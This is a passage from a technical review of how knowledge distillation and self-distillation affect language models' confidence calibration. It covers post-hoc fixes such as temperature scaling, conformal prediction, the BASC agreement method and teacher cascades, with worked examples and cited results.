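The effect on ranking depended on the method. After SDFT, the strict pairwise ranking score fell in two of the four cases (from 0.396 to 0.085 for Qwen3-8B on tool use, for example) and rose in the other two. After SDPO, it rose in all four. Training with a privileged teacher therefore doesn't always destroy the useful information in a student's confidence.

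The SDPO models had lower calibration error than the controls trained by reinforcement learning in three of the four cases. The largest difference was for Olmo 3 7B on science questions, where the SDPO model's error was 28.6 points and the control's was 35.3. The exception was the same model on tool use, where the SDPO model's error was 31.4 points and the control's was 28.6. These results provide little evidence that training with a privileged teacher makes models more overconfident on familiar tasks than other training does.

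Zhang and colleagues also found that SDFT left mean confidence near 100% in Qwen3 models of every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, although the smallest failed almost half the time. But Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on tool use was already 97% before this training. The cause is also unclear from their survey of twelve other models. On the science questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated confidence averaged 100% and its accuracy was 58%, while Claude Opus 4.6's confidence and accuracy were both 84%. Undisclosed differences in training could explain the contrast.

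### Whether the accuracy gains last

The gap narrowed only because the models became more accurate, so it matters whether those gains extend to new problems. The 2,400 chemistry questions cover only six main types, and Kim, Luo and colleagues argue that a model can do well on such a narrow set with short, confident answers. On math problems that differed from the training set, SDPO with the full solution cut the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 40% on AIME and 15% on AMC, an easier competition. Reinforcement learning without a teacher slightly improved accuracy on both.

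The researchers also varied the number of training problems from 1 to 512. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on them and gave answers up to eight times shorter. The fewer problems it trained on, the more accuracy it lost on new ones. A developer who looked only at training scores would see the improvement but miss this loss.

In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) retested SDPO and a related method on code, science, tool use and math, and found that the reported gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems. They attribute most of the gains to overfitting or to reasoning behavior the models already had, not to effective use of the privileged information. If a student keeps its higher confidence on new problems but loses the added accuracy, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy will be wider than before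 training.

### From self-teaching to a larger teacher

Most of this evidence comes from self-distillation, where a model is its own teacher, and only part of it applies when a large model teaches a small one. The selection argument applies best, because a larger teacher also usually succeeds more often than its student.

The argument about hidden information applies less well to larger teachers than to privileged ones. A privileged teacher's advantage comes from information in its prompt, which the student can't work out from the question. A larger teacher's extra knowledge is in its weights, and its success rate depends only on the question. A student could therefore learn to predict which kinds of question its teacher tends to get right, but it would still need evidence about its own success rate.

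A larger teacher that hasn't seen the answer can also express doubt. The 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 182.5 doubt words per answer was a student of DeepSeek-R1, so ordinary distillation from a larger model can evidently leave a student that hedges a lot. But the student may not hedge when it lacks the knowledge to answer, and the other DeepSeek-R1 student's decisive wording on Humanity's Last Exam suggests that students often don't.

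Self-teaching also creates a feedback loop when the teacher is an updated copy of the student, because a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher. A larger model with fixed weights avoids this loop. On math problems, Kim, Luo and colleagues found that even slow updates to the teacher shortened answers and reduced accuracy more than a fixed teacher did. On chemistry questions, however, Zucchet and Linderman found that slow updates were about as stable as a fixed teacher, and that entropy collapsed only when the teacher kept pace with the student.

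A developer can combine the two situations by giving a larger teacher the correct solution. The student would then lack both the teacher's knowledge and the contents of its prompt. To separate the effects, researchers could train one student on outputs the teacher produced with the solution and another on outputs it produced without the solution, then compare their confidence on questions that the teacher can answer unaided but the students can't.

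## Corrections applied after training

A developer can also correct a finished student's confidence without changing its weights. This usually takes much less computation than training the student again. However, developers usually fit these corrections on familiar data, so they may not work on unfamiliar inputs.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the student's logits by one number, T, before the softmax. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on labeled examples held back from training. Scaling doesn't change the student's answers, so its accuracy stays the same. Scaling the teacher before distillation works the same way but doesn't account for the student's lower accuracy.

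Suppose a two-class student always gives its chosen answer a logit of 4, which gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%. It is right on 88% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones.

| Temperature | Confidence on all inputs | Gap on familiar inputs | Gap on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 10 points | 48 points |
| 2 | 88% | 0 | 38 points |
| 5 | 69% | −19 points | 19 points |

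A developer with only familiar data would choose a temperature of 2, which leaves the student 38 points overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. If the data were an equal mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the best temperature would be 5, which leaves the student 19 points underconfident on familiar inputs and 19 points overconfident on unfamiliar ones. No single temperature can correct both, because the student's logit is the same for both kinds of input.

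*Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives the same explanation for failures on real data. Shifted test sets are usually harder than the data used to fit the correction, so they need a different correction. Temperature scaling can still help, as it did in Li and Hoiem's tests, but a large error remained on unfamiliar animal species.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* compared ten corrections on eight tasks, with realistic shifts such as a different medical scanner. For single models, the most effective step was adding photographs of textures to the data used for fitting. The textures were unrelated to the tasks and only about a tenth as numerous as the familiar images. Adding them improved calibration on shifted data but worsened it on familiar data for several tasks, much as in the last row of the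 table. For ensembles, the textures often worsened calibration on shifted data too. The study didn't test distilled students.

Another approach is to choose a separate temperature for each input, as in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022). This can work only if something measurable differs between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. One candidate is the overall size of the logits, which softmax ignores. For example, logits of 6 and 2 give the same confidence as the smaller logits 3 and −1. Another candidate is the distance between an input's internal features and those of known examples, which *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (2023) uses to adjust the temperature. In the eight-task comparison, a method based on logit size did no better than ordinary temperature scaling with the added textures. The distance method helped on some tasks, hurt on others and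 made little difference on many.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one answer with a percentage. The developer chooses a hit rate, such as 90%, and the method makes the sets large enough to contain the right answer at least that often. Huang describes the standard procedure:

1. Collect n labeled examples that the student hasn't trained on.
2. Give each example the score −ln p, where p is the student's probability for the correct answer. A high score means that the student thought the correct answer unlikely.
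3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the permitted miss rate.
4. For a new input, score every possible answer in the same way and return those at or below the threshold.

With 99 examples and a miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th score. If the new input comes from the same source as the examples, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That score therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling within the threshold, even if the student's probabilities are badly wrong.

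The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new input with one of the examples wouldn't change the probabilities. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the student gives correct answers lower probabilities on unfamiliar inputs, more of them fall outside the threshold, and the hit rate drops below the guaranteed level.

With a target of 85%, the two-class student returns only its first choice, which is right 88% of the time on familiar inputs but 50% of the time on unfamiliar ones, so the guarantee fails on the unfamiliar inputs. With a target of 90%, the threshold has to cover some of the student's confident errors, so it returns both answers every time. Those sets always contain the right answer but give the user no information. Huang warns that small models in general often produce valid sets that are too large to be informative.

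The hit rate is also only an average. If a fifth of the inputs are hard, a model could reach 90% by being right on every easy input and half of the hard ones. One variant gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new input. Huang tested this variant on CIFAR-100 with a small, overconfident network, using a larger model's probabilities as the standard. Only 79% of the sets reached the 90% target.

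### Calibration borrowed from a larger model

Huang's thesis also describes a way to correct a small model using a larger one, first published in *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference* (2025). The developer runs both models on unlabeled inputs and measures the divergence between their predictions on each one. Conformal prediction then gives a threshold that the divergence should stay within on, say, 90% of new inputs. In use, the small model runs alone, and the method forms a credal set, which contains every probability distribution within that threshold of the small model's prediction. If new inputs resemble the unlabeled ones, the set has at least a 90% chance of containing the prediction the larger model would have made.

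To get a single prediction, the method finds the lowest and highest probability that each answer has anywhere in the set. It then moves every answer the same fraction b of the way up its range:

q(y) = low(y) + b · (high(y) − low(y))

The value of b makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the small model gives "cat" 90%, "dog" 7% and "fox" 3%, and the threshold is a KL divergence of 0.31 nats. The ranges are then 60% to 100% for "cat", 0% to 34% for "dog" and 0% to 24% for "fox". With b at 0.41, the corrected prediction is 76% for "cat", 14% for "dog" and 10% for "fox".

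The method lowered the small model's ECE by about 4% (apparently percentage points) on three classes of CIFAR-10 and by about 5% on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. The method also beat the Laplace approximation, a low-compute way of averaging over plausible weights, by about 3% and 2% respectively. The gains depended on the settings, and a target hit rate that was too high made both calibration and accuracy worse. Huang didn't compare the method with temperature scaling of the small model, the obvious low-compute alternative. The small models had simpler designs or less precise weights, and Huang doesn't describe them as students of the larger ones.

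The credal sets also became larger as the small model's accuracy fell, so a weak student would again get valid but vague results. On unfamiliar inputs, the method has much the same weakness as a single temperature, because it applies the same correction to a familiar and an unfamiliar input if the student gives the same prediction for both. Huang leaves distribution shift to future work. The fitting data need no labels, so a developer who can collect the new kind of input could refit the threshold, provided that the larger model handles those inputs well.

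### Agreement between two answers

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) proposes BASC, a correction that needs neither correct answers nor a larger model. BASC uses self-consistency, the probability that the model's second answer to a question would match its first. Estimating this for one question takes many answers, but BASC needs only two answers to each of several hundred questions.

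Let U be an existing confidence score, S the self-consistency of the first answer, and B a value of 1 if the second answer matches it and 0 if not. Then

E[B | U] = E[S | U]

Whether a student's two answers match on one question is weak evidence of its self-consistency on that question, but the match rate over many questions with similar scores gives their average self-consistency. If the student's token probabilities are close to 90% on 100 questions and its two answers match on 65 of them, later answers with a similar score get a confidence of 65%. BASC fits this relationship with isotonic regression, which produces a step function that never falls as the score rises. After the fitting, the student answers each question only once.

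The simplest correction adjusts the student's token probabilities. Another method trains a small model to predict agreement from the student's internal activations, then corrects that prediction. Zollo and colleagues tested both methods on nine reasoning models, including Qwen3-14B and two students of DeepSeek-R1. On familiar questions, average expected calibration error (ECE) was 19.7 points for uncorrected token probabilities, 6.9 for corrected token probabilities and 8.3 for the small model's corrected predictions.

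They then fitted the correction on one kind of question and tested it on another. To test it across languages, they divided math problems in eight languages into groups, such as Romance and non-Romance, fitted the correction on one group, and tested it on the other. They did the same with two sets of math problems and with three sets of science and general-knowledge questions.

| Average ECE after a change (points) | Language | Math set | Question set |
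|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 13.5 | 10.1 | 29.0 |
| Confidence stated in words | 17.5 | 13.5 | 39.8 |
| BASC on token probabilities | 8.1 | 14.0 | 18.0 |
| BASC with learned score | 7.6 | 9.5 | 15.7 |
| Agreement among 100 sampled answers | 4.5 | 3.5 | 14.1 |

Under language shift, the learned score had an average ECE of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. It also did best among the single-answer methods after the other changes, though its lead on math was small. Directly correcting token probabilities made them worse when the math set changed, evidently because the link between token probability and agreement differed between the two sets.

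The method in the last row needs no fitting, so a change of data can't spoil the correction. Its remaining error of 14.1 points on the question sets arises because a model can answer consistently and still be wrong. A student that gives the same wrong answer every time has perfect self-consistency, and BASC would train toward high confidence in that answer. Xi and colleagues found such repeated errors in Qwen3-14B. BASC's mathematical guarantee covers only self-consistency, and it doesn't hold under distribution shift.

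### Abstaining or asking the teacher

A system can also use confidence to decide whether the student should answer at all. In a cascade, the student handles a query if its highest probability reaches a threshold τ, and otherwise passes it to the teacher:

keep the student's answer if maxₖ qₖ ≥ τ

Passing a query from the distilled model to its teacher helps only if the teacher does better on it. If the query is an image of the letter K and both models can only output digits, the teacher can't answer correctly either, so some systems also need the option to decline.

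The student's exact probabilities matter less here than their order. If the system sends the 40% of queries with the lowest confidence to the teacher, halving every confidence value would not change which queries it sends. Suppose, for illustration, that a student can answer 60 of 100 queries correctly and the teacher gets 90% right on any selection.

| How the student ranks its answers | Wrong answers among the 40 passed on | Accuracy of the whole system |
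|---|---|---|
| Well | 35 | 91% |
| At random | 16 | 72% |
| Surest when wrong | 0 | 56% |

In the last row, the system sends the teacher 40 queries that the student would have answered correctly and keeps all 40 of the student's errors. It does worse than the student alone, despite using the teacher. Temperature scaling can't fix this for a two-class student, because it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. Raising the threshold can also make the remaining answers less accurate, because the errors are the last answers sent to the teacher. Qwen3-14B answered York with a stated confidence of 85, so the system would have kept that answer at any threshold up to 85.

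Chuang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of routing in *Confident or Seek Stronger*, using eight small language models, two larger ones and 14 datasets. Routing worked best with confidence measures that ranked right answers above wrong ones. Confidence stated in words consistently did poorly. A measure could also work on one dataset and fail on another. When Phi-3.5-mini was asked whether its own answer was correct, the probability it gave to "True" ranked answers well on a set of arithmetic problems but not on common-sense questions.

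The most encouraging result for unfamiliar queries came from a probe, a small classifier that uses the language model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answer is right. Chuang and colleagues trained one version on 13 datasets and tested it on a 14th, where it was still among the three best of the eight measures. The datasets were all standard tests of reasoning, reading or knowledge, so queries in real use may differ more from the probe's training data than the 14th dataset did.

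Setting the threshold is a separate problem. Chuang and colleagues found that the spread of confidence values depended more on the small model and the confidence measure than on the dataset. They used this to choose thresholds for a new dataset without any data from it. But if a student's confidence depends so little on the dataset that it hardly changes when the questions get harder, a fixed threshold will pass on about the same share of queries as before, even though the student needs much more help.

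Zollo and colleagues studied abstention on familiar questions, without a teacher model. Using BASC's learned score to choose which answers to decline raised accuracy more than using token probabilities or stated confidence. With stated confidence, accuracy stopped improving once the system declined about half of the questions.

Exact probabilities do matter when a developer sets the threshold directly, for example at 75% because 75% reliability is acceptable. Huang compared this rule with one that learns its cutoff from inputs the larger model has already processed. The goal was for a chosen share of the small model's answer sets to meet the larger model's standard. On CIFAR-100, where the small model was overconfident, the fixed threshold left too many inputs to the small model and generally missed the goal, while the learned cutoff met it. On multiple-choice telecommunications questions,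 a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model was underconfident, and the fixed threshold passed more questions to the larger model than necessary. With a goal of 75%, the learned cutoff reduced the share passed on by about 60% but made answer sets about 20% larger. Its guarantee again assumes that new inputs resemble those used to learn the cutoff.

*Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) examines both kinds of error on corrupted inputs. It calls them overconfident acceptance, where the small model answers inputs that it should pass on, and underconfident deferral, where it passes on so many that the cascade saves little computation. A developer can notice underconfident deferral from the teacher's workload. Overconfident acceptance is harder to spot because the teacher never sees those queries, so a developer would have to send the teacher a random sample of the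 student's confident answers to check.
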